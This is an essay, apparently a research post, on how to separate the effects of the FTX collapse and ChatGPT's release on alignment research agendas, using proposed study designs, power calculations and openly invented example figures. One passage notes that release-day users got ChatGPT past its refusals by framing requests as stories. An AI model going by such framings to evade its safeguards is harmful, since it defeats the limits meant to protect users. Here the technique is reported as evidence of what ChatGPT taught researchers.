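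People may misremember how satisfied they used to be, but the annual survey had opened before the collapse, so Rethink Priorities could also compare people who responded before and after the crisis began. The later respondents were less satisfied. More engaged members tend to answer early, which could have produced a false decline, but satisfaction fell at every level of engagement. The damage persisted about a year later, when Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found slightly less trust in key organisations than in December 2022, and 41 percent of respondents agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum.

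The FTX collapse could have changed what researchers worked on by making them distrust effective altruism, even if another donor had replaced every lost FTX grant. A theorist who no longer wanted a public connection with the movement might have left a small institute close to it for a university department or a company. Most jobs in agent foundations were probably at such institutes, so leaving would have tended to move her into prosaic alignment work.

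Alignment researchers may have reacted less strongly than these averages suggest. Respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned and less inclined to distance themselves from the movement, although they reported more short-term harm to their mental health. The survey covered attitudes, not research topics. It could also have missed the people who mattered most here, because Rethink Priorities acknowledges that those badly hurt by the crisis may have left the community before answering.

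Reputational damage affects a difference-in-differences estimate in the same way as the higher bar. Any effect it had equally on grantees and non-grantees cancels out. If it affected grantees more, because people knew where their money had come from, the extra effect is counted as an effect of lost income.

### What followed from ChatGPT's release

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, which gave journalists, politicians and students choosing a field a reason to consider alignment, many for the first time. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier models of the same generation, which made experiments on a capable chat model cheap. A researcher might start testing language models without changing her mind about AI, because the experiments now cost less, because a company has advertised a job, or because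 all her students want to work on these models.

The evidence effect in the equation therefore includes the effects of jobs and cheaper tools as well as changed beliefs. In the "mostly funding" version of the invented field, ChatGPT moved the prosaic share by 6 points. Perhaps 3 came from changed beliefs, 2 from jobs and 1 from cheaper tools. A study that measured all 6 points correctly but attributed them all to evidence would report twice the true effect of evidence.

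Money attracted by ChatGPT is part of the total effect of its release, though it is easy to misclassify. Suppose a wealthy programmer tries ChatGPT in January 2023, becomes worried about AI and pays a theorist to study language models. The theorist changes topic because of the money, but without ChatGPT there would have been no grant. Statisticians call such a grant a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. The loss of FTX money is not part of ChatGPT's effect, because FTX would have failed in November 2022 whether or not OpenAI had released anything.

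Adjusting for all the money each researcher received in 2023, as though it were a third independent cause, would mean comparing people who received equal sums. That would remove the part of ChatGPT's effect that worked through new grants. It would also remove part of the collapse's effect, since grants in 2023 included replacements for FTX money. The adjustment could also introduce bias. If donors favoured adaptable researchers, those who lost an FTX grant would on average be more adaptable than those who received the same total without losing one. The comparison would then mix the effect of the collapse with differences in adaptability. Adjustment makes sense only for the narrower question of what ChatGPT would have changed if it had attracted no money, and even then it needs further assumptions.

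Grants are hard to attribute to a single cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $13 million on AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022. One recipient was Ought, which the Future Fund had also supported. The increase may reflect alarm or excitement after ChatGPT, an effort to fill the gap that FTX left, or growth that was already planned. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. That plan is also hard to attribute, because government programmes take months to design and some of the work on it probably preceded ChatGPT.

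The timing of career moves can mislead in the same way. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy announced that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to work full-time on AI safety, studying standards that could stop companies from deploying dangerous systems. He and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and had been preparing for this step for over a year, since before ChatGPT's release. The date alone therefore doesn't show that he was reacting to ChatGPT, although he did write in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* that he had become increasingly excited about such work.

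### How much of the evidence was new?

Alignment researchers could use a close relative of ChatGPT for most of 2022. In January OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for paying programmers. In the accompanying research, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anyone following the field could see that human feedback made models much more useful. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, later told MIT Technology Review that the same basic models had been available for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

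Other results that year surprised people who had made explicit predictions. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13 percent by the end of June 2022. Google's Minerva model, published that month, scored 50 percent.

In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts at Open Philanthropy were widely read in the field, moved her median date for transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) to about 2040. Two years earlier, it had been about 2050. She also raised the chance of its arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The change came partly from rethinking the problem, in particular from deciding that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Her update shows that someone in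 the field could become much more concerned about the near future without seeing ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many others did.

By September, the Future Fund had already funded work on existing systems, including $6 million for projects on safety problems of large language models, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. It was also reconsidering its views, and that month it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates, which included a 20 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043. The prize ended with the fund, so the collapse also removed an incentive to produce evidence about AI. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest offered at most $50,000 per essay.

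A few people had already seen a model stronger than ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangerous behaviour, and more than 50 eventually took part. ARC, which had to give up FTX money, also tested the model before its public release and so had early evidence about AI. Coding its staff's exposure to evidence as beginning on 30 November would be wrong, but confidentiality would make the right date hard to find.

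Earlier evidence complicates any measurement taken in October 2022. A theorist who was persuaded by Minerva in July, applied for a grant in September and published her first experiment in February would appear in the data as having changed after ChatGPT. Part of ChatGPT's apparent effect would therefore be a trend that began in the summer. Researchers who had already switched by October would not count as changing, and the release would seem to have had little effect on them because they had less left to learn.

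The wider profession seems to have changed its forecasts later. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 738 machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in autumn 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only a year between a similar survey in 2016 and the one in 2022.

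Few of these researchers can have depended on FTX funding, so lost grants are very unlikely to explain the 13-year shift. ChatGPT is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 between the two surveys, and AI Impacts recruited from more conferences and journals the second time. The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. The surveys are decent evidence that opinion changed, but much weaker evidence of how much ChatGPT changed it or of what anyone chose to work on.

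If alignment researchers were more like Cotra than like the average conference author, ChatGPT gave them less new evidence than it gave the profession. But even well-informed people probably learned something. Within days, users had found many ways to make ChatGPT give answers that OpenAI had trained it to refuse, such as asking for them as part of a story. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, posted on 2 December. Researchers already knew from InstructGPT that human feedback could make a model more helpful, but ChatGPT showed how easily the public could get around the limits that such training was supposed to set. That gave even people who had expected the model's abilities a reason to study prosaic methods.

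The public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT was informative too. OpenAI's own staff had not expected it, and by January 2023 Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion in the company. A researcher who had known since the spring what such models could do might still not have known how much money would now go into building better ones. If she concluded that powerful AI would come sooner and be built with current methods, her evidence was other people's reaction to ChatGPT. Researchers who had tested GPT-4 in the autumn offer a possible check. If they kept their agendas after seeing a stronger model in private and changed them only after the public saw a weaker one, the models' abilities would be unlikely to explain the change.

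## Comparing researchers by their dependence on FTX money

ChatGPT reached every alignment researcher on the same day, but their dependence on FTX ranged from none to total. The strongest available design is to rank researchers by how much they relied on FTX, record each person's agenda from before November 2022, and compare how the agendas changed afterwards. No published study seems to have done this, so the design is a proposal, and the switching rates and sample sizes in its examples are invented.

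### How the comparison would work

A study would start with a list of people doing alignment research in October 2022, compiled only from records that existed then. A list drawn up in 2024 would omit people who had lost a grant and left the field, and the collapse may have affected them most. Names could come from papers, forum posts, staff pages and other funders' databases. For instance, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023. People funded before the collapse could serve as a comparison group, since they held similar small grants from a different funder. Later grantees are less suitable because they had to clear a higher bar and some may have applied only because FTX had failed. The comparison group would also have gaps, because 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their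 grants.

Each researcher then needs an exposure score. The most direct measure is the share of next year's income that they expected from FTX, so someone expecting $60,000 from FTX and $20,000 from teaching scores 0.75. Past grants are a poor substitute. One Future Fund grant paid $37,500 for three months of AI safety research and was public by July 2022. That money had probably run out by November, so the recipient would have lost only the chance of a renewal.

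Next, someone who doesn't know who had FTX money classifies each researcher's agenda from records up to October 2022, and again for October 2023. The outcome is whether the researcher has left the earlier topic. People who gave up alignment research altogether count as having left.

The analyst compares funded and unfunded researchers who started with the same agenda at a similar career stage. The gap between them estimates the effect of losing FTX money in a world where ChatGPT exists, if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. The analyst can check that condition by running the same comparison from October 2021 to October 2022, when it should show no gap. The check works only for people whose records go back to October 2021, and many Future Fund grantees were new to the field.

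### What the grant list contains

The Future Fund's website is gone, but a surviving copy of its public grants list has 112 entries. Twenty of these grants fund technical AI safety research or prizes to encourage it. The breakdown below sorts those twenty by their short descriptions.

| Agenda | Grants | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning systems, research | 7 | $7.3 million | Ought's research assistant, Elicit |
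| Current machine learning systems, prizes | 4 | $0.5 million | A contest to find tasks where larger language models do worse |
| Theory | 2 | $1.7 million | Lionel Levine's group at Cornell |
| Unclear from the description | 7 | $0.4 million | Six months of research on AI safety |

The remaining AI entries include training programmes, policy work, a book and a survey by AI Impacts.

Prosaic work received 79 percent of the $9.9 million. Without Ought's $5 million the share falls to 57 percent, which is still a majority. So the agenda that lost the most FTX money was also the one that ChatGPT made more attractive. (Dollars may understate the loss to theory, since $1.7 million could matter more to a small theoretical field than $7.8 million to prosaic work, which companies also paid for.)

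A prosaic researcher who lost a grant had less money to continue and, after ChatGPT, more reason to. If many such researchers left prosaic work, ChatGPT is an unlikely cause. If few did, either the money mattered little or the added reason to stay made up for losing it. Both events could have encouraged theorists to move to prosaic work, so separating the causes matters most for them. But the list has only two grants for theory, which covered too few people for any statistical method to be much use. One funded Levine, his students and his collaborators, and the other paid a mathematician's salary for between one and a half and three years.

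The copy is also far from complete. By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 119 grants and investments of less than $50,000, but the copy has only 14 of that size. It also lacks the $1.25 million that ARC received. A study that relied on the copy would miss many of the individuals who depended most on the fund, and would put some of them in the comparison group by mistake. If 40 percent of funded researchers and 28 percent of unfunded ones switched topic, but a tenth of the people labelled unfunded had FTX grants, the measured gap would be 10.8 percentage points instead of 12. The fund's internal records, if the bankruptcy estate still has them, would be a much better source.

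### Who got the grants

Regrantors made more than 30 grants for talent development and career transitions, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. Someone who takes a career-transition grant in May is likely to be working on something new a year later, whether or not the funder survives. FTX grantees could therefore have changed topic more often than other researchers even if FTX had never failed, and anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute that difference to the collapse.

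Unsuccessful applicants to the fund would make a better comparison group than researchers who never applied. In the open call, first reviewers gave about 20 percent of the 1,700 or so applications at least six out of ten, and the fund supported 18 percent of those. That leaves roughly 280 well-rated applications without a grant, though they cover every cause the fund supported. The first score can't have decided much, since fewer than one in five well-rated applications succeeded. An analyst would therefore need to know about the later deliberations too, and couldn't just compare applicants just above and below a cut-off score, who should be alike in most other ways.

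The fund also came close to running an experiment by partly randomising who became a regrantor, with a budget, and who became a grant recommender, without one. A reader commenting on its June update compared this to the random assignment of judges, which economists use to study sentencing. If two theorists each had a friend in the programme, and chance gave only one of the friends a budget, the theorist whose friend had the budget was more likely to get FTX money, for a reason unrelated to her research.

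This approach would require the assignment records and some knowledge of who knew whom. It might still be too weak, because more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. It would also measure the effect of getting an FTX grant and then losing it, and the grant could have changed someone's agenda over the summer.

### Promises, payments and clawbacks

Comparing FTX grantees with each other removes some of the selection problem, because the same fund chose them all. By November 2022, some had received their whole grant and others had only a promise. If those still waiting for money changed topic more often, lost income would explain this better than the kind of person FTX liked to support. The two groups would still differ somewhat. A three-month grant to a student was probably paid at once, while a three-year university grant may have come in instalments, so those still waiting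 may have been more senior and slower to change topic. The public list gives grant amounts but no payment dates.

Even grantees with cash in the bank could not be sure of keeping it. Bankruptcy law lets a failed company recover, or claw back, certain earlier payments so that creditors paid just before the failure don't do better than the rest. Under section 547 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code (2024), a trustee can reverse a payment made in the 90 days before the filing. For FTX, that period began on 13 August 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58. Avoidance Powers*, the company must also have been insolvent, and the payment must have gone to a creditor for a debt that already existed. For insiders, such as a company's directors, the period is a year.

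A charitable grant may not meet these conditions. A gift settles a debt only if the donor had already made a legally binding promise to give it. The payment also has to come from one of the companies in the bankruptcy, and payments in the ordinary course of business may be exempt.

Payments made before 13 August were also at risk. A separate rule on fraudulent transfers goes back two years, according to a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, a guide for worried grantees, explained that these claims are harder to prove and tend to target larger or irregular transfers. The Future Fund was less than two years old at the time of the filing, so all its grants fell within the longer period. The 90-day line therefore separates, at best, higher-risk payments from lower-risk ones.

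A study could compare two researchers who each received $50,000, one on 1 August and the other on 1 September. Both had the money when FTX failed, so any difference between them would come from fear of having to repay it. This is a narrower question than what happens when income stops, and there may be too few grantees to answer it. All 112 entries in the surviving list are dated 27 July 2022, so only later instalments could fall within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing.

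Grantees had reason to fear demands for repayment long after the collapse. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on the bankruptcy examiner's findings, says the FTX companies collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The companies concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in, yet the post's author knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demands. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for most new claims passed only in November 2024. A cautious grantee might have left her grant unspent for two years, and payment records would not show that she had lost the use of it.

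### Company teams and biosecurity researchers

Safety teams at AI companies saw ChatGPT without losing FTX grants, so they might show the effect of its release alone. FTX's investment in Anthropic is a minor complication, since the company already had the money. A bigger problem is that company researchers mostly worked on current systems already, which left them little room to move towards prosaic work. Their agendas could stay the same even if ChatGPT had a large effect on theorists elsewhere. Their employers also influenced what they studied, and some of them had used stronger models before ChatGPT's release.

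Biosecurity researchers offer the opposite comparison, since many lost FTX money but they learned little from ChatGPT about preventing pandemics, including deliberate ones. By mid-June the Future Fund had made 30 biosecurity grants worth $30 million, more than it gave to AI. These grants were different in kind from its AI grants, though. Three that the fund's own staff had found accounted for $18 million, including a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company testing a Covid vaccine. HelixNano's employees are a poor match for students on summer grants in AI safety. The 16 biosecurity grants from the open call are a closer match, since they supported projects on protective equipment and on strengthening the bioweapons convention, among others.

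A study that included both fields would have four groups. The table gives made-up figures for the share of researchers in each group who left their earlier topic within a year.

| Field | FTX-funded | Not FTX-funded | Funding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Biosecurity | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Difference between fields | 22 points | 18 points | 4 points |

Let tA and tB be the shares who would have changed topic anyway in alignment and biosecurity. If losing FTX money has the same effect f in both fields, and ChatGPT affects only alignment, the four numbers are

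```
alignment, FTX-funded        tA + f + e + i = 40
alignment, not funded        tA + e         = 28
biosecurity, FTX-funded      tB + f         = 18
biosecurity, not funded      tB             = 10
```

The biosecurity gap then gives a funding effect of 8 points. The alignment gap of 12 points includes the same funding effect, so the interaction must account for the other 4. With the alignment data alone, we could estimate only the sum of the two.

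The 18-point gap between the unfunded groups equals e + (tA − tB), so it measures the effect of ChatGPT only if normal turnover was the same in both fields. Alignment was a young, growing field, so its researchers may have changed topic often in any year. If 20 percent of them would have moved anyway, ChatGPT explains only 8 of the 18 points. Records from the year before would help estimate normal turnover in both fields, although fading interest in Covid may have made biosecurity unusual then too.

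The estimate of the interaction depends on equally strong assumptions. ChatGPT may have convinced some biosecurity researchers that AI was the more urgent problem, even if it taught them little about pandemics. Those who had just lost a grant were looking for new work and could act on that conclusion. If this made FTX-funded biosecurity researchers 3 points more likely to leave, losing the money alone would explain 5 points instead of 8, and the interaction in alignment would be 7 instead of 4. f may also differ between the two fields, because an alignment researcher without a grant could apply to an AI company, while someone designing face masks may have had fewer job options.

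Spillover distorts both gaps, because Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher funding bar covered biosecurity as well as AI. Suppose the collapse shifted the unfunded alignment group by 3 points and the unfunded biosecurity group by 1. Its full effects on grantees would then be 15 points in alignment and 9 in biosecurity, and the interaction would be 6 points. Comparing grantees only with unfunded researchers on secure university salaries would partly solve this, because other funders' decisions would hardly have affected those researchers. But professors change topic less readily than people on short grants, so the comparison would again be between unlike people.

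### How many researchers a study would need

The real fields may be too small for any of this. Statisticians describe a study's sensitivity by its power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual target is 80 percent, with no more than a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a study finds 60 exposed and 120 unexposed alignment researchers, and about 30 percent of them switch topic. The calculation is

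```
standard error    = √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/60 + 1/120)) = 0.072
difference needed = 2.8 × 0.072 = 0.20
```

The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance between such samples. The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5 percent risk of a false positive and 0.84 for the 80 percent power. The study could therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, such as 43 percent against 23 percent.

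If the true gap were 12 points, as in the example, the study would have a little under a 40 percent chance of detecting it. If it did, it would overstate the gap, because an estimate has to exceed 14 points to be statistically significant with this sample. Detecting a 12-point gap with 80 percent power would take about 170 exposed and 340 unexposed researchers, or 510 in total, but McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers in the whole field in 2022. Even 60 exposed researchers is optimistic, because only a handful of entries on the surviving list fund the time of a single named alignment researcher.

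Researchers in the same organisation also tend to move together, for example when an institute closes or changes direction. If everyone in the sample worked in teams of five and the correlation within teams were 0.3, the variance would rise by a factor of 2.2 and the smallest detectable gap would grow from 20 points to 30.

The sample would be too small to detect the interaction. With another 60 exposed and 120 unexposed people in biosecurity, and the switching rates in the table, the estimate of 4 points would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −14 to 22. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power would take about 44 times as many people in every group, or nearly 16,000 in total.

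A small study could still rule out extreme answers. If the measured gap in the alignment sample were 12 points, the interval would run from roughly −2 to 26. The collapse might then have had no effect, but a 40-point effect like the one in the earlier "mostly funding" example would be very unlikely. Graded exposure scores may help a little, since they distinguish a researcher who lost a tenth of her income from one who lost all of it.

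### Economists and federal funding

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used a similar design on a much larger population in *Science under Threat?* In early 2025, US federal agencies began screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", and the press published lists of the words. The study tested whether economists at universities that relied more on federal money then wrote less about the topics those words refer to.

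It covered 28,081 working papers, which economists circulate before journals review them, from January 2020 to June 2026. A US university counted as exposed if the federal share of its research spending was above the median, and a US paper counted as exposed if at least half of its authors worked at such universities. Many of the 197 flagged terms have unrelated meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares and "bias" can mean a statistical error, so a language model classified whether each use in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment. The outcome was whether an abstract used any flagged term in one of those senses.

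| Comparison | Change in share of papers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed against other US papers | −2.7 points | 0.025 |
| Exposed US papers against UK papers | −3.0 points | 0.068 |
| Same authors, by their university before 2025 | −1.2 points | 0.22 |
| Same authors, by the team on each paper | −2.7 points | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if exposure made no difference. Exposed and other US papers had followed similar trends before 2025. To test whether chance could explain the first result, Rohner and colleagues also shuffled the "exposed" label among US universities 100,000 times. Only 4.5 percent of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.

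The third row is the closest to the design for alignment researchers, because it follows the same people and fixes their exposure in advance, but its result is the weakest. Even with thousands of authors in the sample, that row alone doesn't rule out an effect of zero. The fourth row's result is stronger, but authors choose their teams, so the policy could have changed who worked with whom. The study found no clear sign that it did.

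The comparison with the UK tests for spillover. If the policy had also changed what economists wrote at less exposed American universities, their papers should have changed relative to those of British economists, but they did not. Alignment research has no comparison group as far removed from the FTX collapse, although researchers on government grants in countries with few effective altruists might come close.

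Comparing researchers by their exposure to a funder can also pick up effects other than lost income. Only 17.7 percent of the US papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the decline persisted when the economists excluded those papers. It also did not deepen after a university announced layoffs or a hiring freeze. The economists concluded that self-censorship explained the decline better than cancelled grants did. A comparison of FTX grantees could likewise pick up the damage to trust that followed the collapse, as well as the loss of funding.

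The environmental results suggest that word counts can be a poor measure of what researchers study. The flagged words cover only about a quarter of the papers on environmental topics. Exposed authors used those words less, but a separate classification of each paper's subject showed no clear change relative to other US papers, so some authors may have changed their vocabulary but not their topic. After ChatGPT's release, alignment researchers had a reason to add "language models" to descriptions of work they were already doing. A study should therefore classify papers by problem and method and ignore fashionable words.

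### Young workers and interest rates

The "Canaries" studies of the US job market examine the effect of ChatGPT's release, and the confounder is financial, because interest rates had been rising since March 2022, which made companies more cautious about hiring just as AI tools arrived. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming, with jobs it can't. They found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held up.

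They compared jobs within the same company in the same month to remove the effect of interest rates. If higher rates lead a company to cut all its hiring by a tenth, the cut affects exposed and unexposed jobs equally and drops out of the comparison. Critics object that rates may not affect all jobs equally. A software company short of cash may stop hiring junior programmers but keep hiring sales staff, and the comparison would then attribute the difference to AI. They also note that technology companies were already cutting back in 2022, before ChatGPT could have replaced anyone.

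The equivalent for alignment research would be to compare researchers whose salaries came from FTX money with colleagues at the same organisation whose salaries came from other funds. Damage to the organisation's reputation and its managers' opinion of ChatGPT would affect both groups. But if the managers had used FTX's money for their newest projects, the people on those projects might have been the most willing to change direction after ChatGPT, and their change of direction would look like an effect of losing the grant.

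## Dating the change in posts, papers and applications

Comparing October 2022 with October 2023 doesn't show when each researcher changed agenda. If FTX grantees began to leave theory in the third week of November, ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November, can't be the reason. But an analyst could only know this from records that follow a decision quickly. The response lag, from decision to first record, varies widely by kind of record, and the lags below are rough.

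| Record | Usual response lag | Could it register a change before ChatGPT came out? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Days | Yes, if the post was short |
| Applications to programmes and funders | Weeks | Only if a deadline fell in the gap |
| Preprints | Months | Almost never |
| Conference papers | About a year | No |

Posts are the quickest records, but they are also the weakest evidence of a research agenda. A theorist can write a post about language models in an afternoon and go back to theory the next morning. A conference paper usually represents months of work, but its date is a poor guide to when that work began. Preprint servers record the day a paper first appeared, but a paper posted on 20 November 2022 probably reports experiments from the summer.

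### Records from the nineteen days

The Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts about alignment, is the obvious place to look, because every post has a date and many are short. Nobody seems to have published a count of its posts by topic for November 2022. A count would be quick to make but hard to interpret. Many of the most popular posts on the EA Forum in those weeks were about the FTX collapse, and alignment researchers were presumably reading them, so a drop in posts on theory could mean that theorists had changed agenda or only that they were distracted. Some of the Alignment Forum posts published that month must also have been started before the bankruptcy.

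An application is better evidence than a post, since the applicant offers to spend months on a topic. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), then run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. None of its application deadlines fell between FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* gives 15 May as the deadline for the summer round. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the winter round on 8 October, and applications closed on 24 October, eighteen days before the bankruptcy. The next deadline was 7 May 2023, more than five months after ChatGPT's release.

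The winter applicants are still useful because they had to answer questions set by particular mentors, so the programme's files should show what each of them wanted to work on just before FTX failed. An analyst with access could compare those answers with what the same people published in 2023. The answers would give a good "before" measurement for newcomers, whom publication records mostly miss, but the comparison could not separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release.

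The list of mentors also changed. In October 2022 it included Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who all worked largely on theory. None of them was on the list for the winter of 2023–24, which leaned towards people who study current models. But a mentor can skip a round for many reasons, and the list changes only about twice a year, which is too rarely to date a shift to within nineteen days.

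Grant applications might date a change of agenda better than posts or papers. If a theorist had sent the Long-Term Future Fund a proposal in October and replaced it on 20 November with one about testing language models, the two versions would show that she changed agenda before ChatGPT's release. The applications Open Philanthropy invited from grantees affected by FTX's collapse are less promising, because it reportedly asked for their old proposals. So far, no public record seems to show an alignment researcher changing agenda between the collapse and ChatGPT's release.

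### What the conference counts show

Large-scale counts of research topics exist only for conference papers. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five AI conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, but the share of language-model papers still rose from under 4 percent to 19 percent.

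Few of the people who write for these conferences can have depended on FTX grants, so the loss of those grants does not explain the rise. ChatGPT may explain much of it, but in the same data, papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year when language-model papers roughly tripled. ChatGPT is not a diffusion model, and image generators of this kind had reached the public months before it, so evidently a topic could grow quickly in 2023 for reasons other than ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban do not claim to know what caused the growth they measured.

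Changes in terminology also complicate keyword counts. At ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, the number of papers labeled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of those papers would have been labeled "pre-trained language models" a few years earlier, since that term's use at ACL peaked in 2021. Counting every keyword that contains "language model" avoids this problem.

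The best count of safety papers comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which is mainly about how little AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Their definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
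|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

(The figure for 2021 and 2022 is what remains of their total of 2,182 after subtracting the other years.)

The steepest proportional rise came in 2024. Allowing for a lag of about a year, the timing fits a response to ChatGPT and a response to the loss of FTX money equally well. It also fits a response to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

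The row for 2023 mixes work from before and after November 2022. Two of the ten conferences, AAAI and ICLR, closed submissions for their 2023 meetings in August and September 2022, before either event. They supplied 3,293 of that year's 10,736 papers, or 31 percent. If an analyst sorted papers by submission deadline instead of by year, ICLR 2023 would be the last large meeting unaffected by either event. ICML 2023, whose deadline was in late January, would be among the first for which authors could have changed their papers in response to both. None of the ten conferences seems to have had a deadline between 11 and 30 November, so sorting by deadline still would not isolate the effect of the FTX collapse.

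Part of the growth also comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety research. They count research on adversarial attacks as safety if the target is a large language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow image classifier. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count in 2024, even though she might see both as the same problem. This rule is reasonable for measuring how much research concerns highly capable systems, but as a measure of research agendas, it counts people as new to safety when they have only changed which systems they study.

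### Agent foundations: a falling share of a growing field

Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro. It is tempting to conclude that theorists abandoned their work. Converting the shares to counts gives a different picture:

```
2020:  17.6% of 34    = about 6 papers
2025:  0.6% of 1,282  = about 8 papers
```

Silva and Oduro found 37 agent foundations papers over the six years. About 23 of them came from the four years between the first and last, or roughly 6 a year, so output hardly changed. The share fell sharply because other safety papers went from 28 to about 1,274. If those had stayed at 28, agent foundations would have made up 22 percent of safety papers in 2025, more than at the start. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers, even though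 its output grew from about 19 papers to over 400.

The events of November 2022 may have affected theory even though the number of papers stayed flat. If agent foundations had grown as fast as the rest of the field, there would have been about 273 papers in 2025. Lost funding might have prevented some of that growth, and so might newcomers' preference for language models after ChatGPT. The conference counts rule out a large fall in published theory, but they don't show how much theory people would otherwise have written.

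The figures are also uncertain. If we treat the 34 papers of 2020 as a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of agent foundations runs from about 8 to 34 percent, and Silva and Oduro flag shares from years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. For 2025, classification errors matter more. If 0.5 percent of the other safety papers that year were misclassified agent foundations papers, the count would rise from 8 to 14. Errors of that size are quite possible, because when a second language model sorted a sample of safety and ethics papers into broad types of research, its labels matched the first model's for only 85 percent of them.

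Much alignment work never reaches a main conference. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and theorists in particular often publish on forums. The six or so papers a year that Silva and Oduro counted from theorists may be a small and unusual part of what theorists wrote.

### Who changed the mix

Publication counts alone cannot separate switching from entry, but a dataset that identifies authors can. Everyone in the field belongs to one of three groups: stayers, who were active before and after; leavers, who were active only before; and newcomers, who were active only after. If each group's name stands for the percentage of its members who do prosaic work, the change in the field's prosaic share is exactly

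```
change = (stayers after − stayers before)
       + n × (newcomers − stayers after)
       − l × (leavers − stayers before)
```

Here n is the fraction of people in the later field who are newcomers, and l is the fraction of people in the earlier field who left. The first line measures switching, the second measures entry, and the third measures departures.

In an invented field of 100 researchers, 50 do prosaic work in October 2022. Twenty people then leave, 15 of them theorists. Of the 80 who stay, 45 already do prosaic work and 3 theorists switch to it. Forty newcomers arrive, 36 of whom do prosaic work. The prosaic share is now 84 out of 120, or 70 percent, a rise of 20 points as in the earlier examples. Entry accounts for 10 points of the rise, departures for 6.25, and the three people who switched for only 3.75.

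If departures were concentrated among people who had just lost FTX grants, that would suggest the loss of funding caused them. A large change due to new entrants would be easier to attribute to ChatGPT, but still not safely, because the collapse also removed grants that might have brought new theorists into the field.

Conference data are poor material for this calculation because most authors appear only once. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 people who wrote them, only 4,564 had two or more papers in the set. An analyst could not observe the other 78 percent changing topic even if many of them did. (Roytburg and Miller also define safety much more broadly. Among the papers in both datasets that they classed as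 safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27 percent in that class.)

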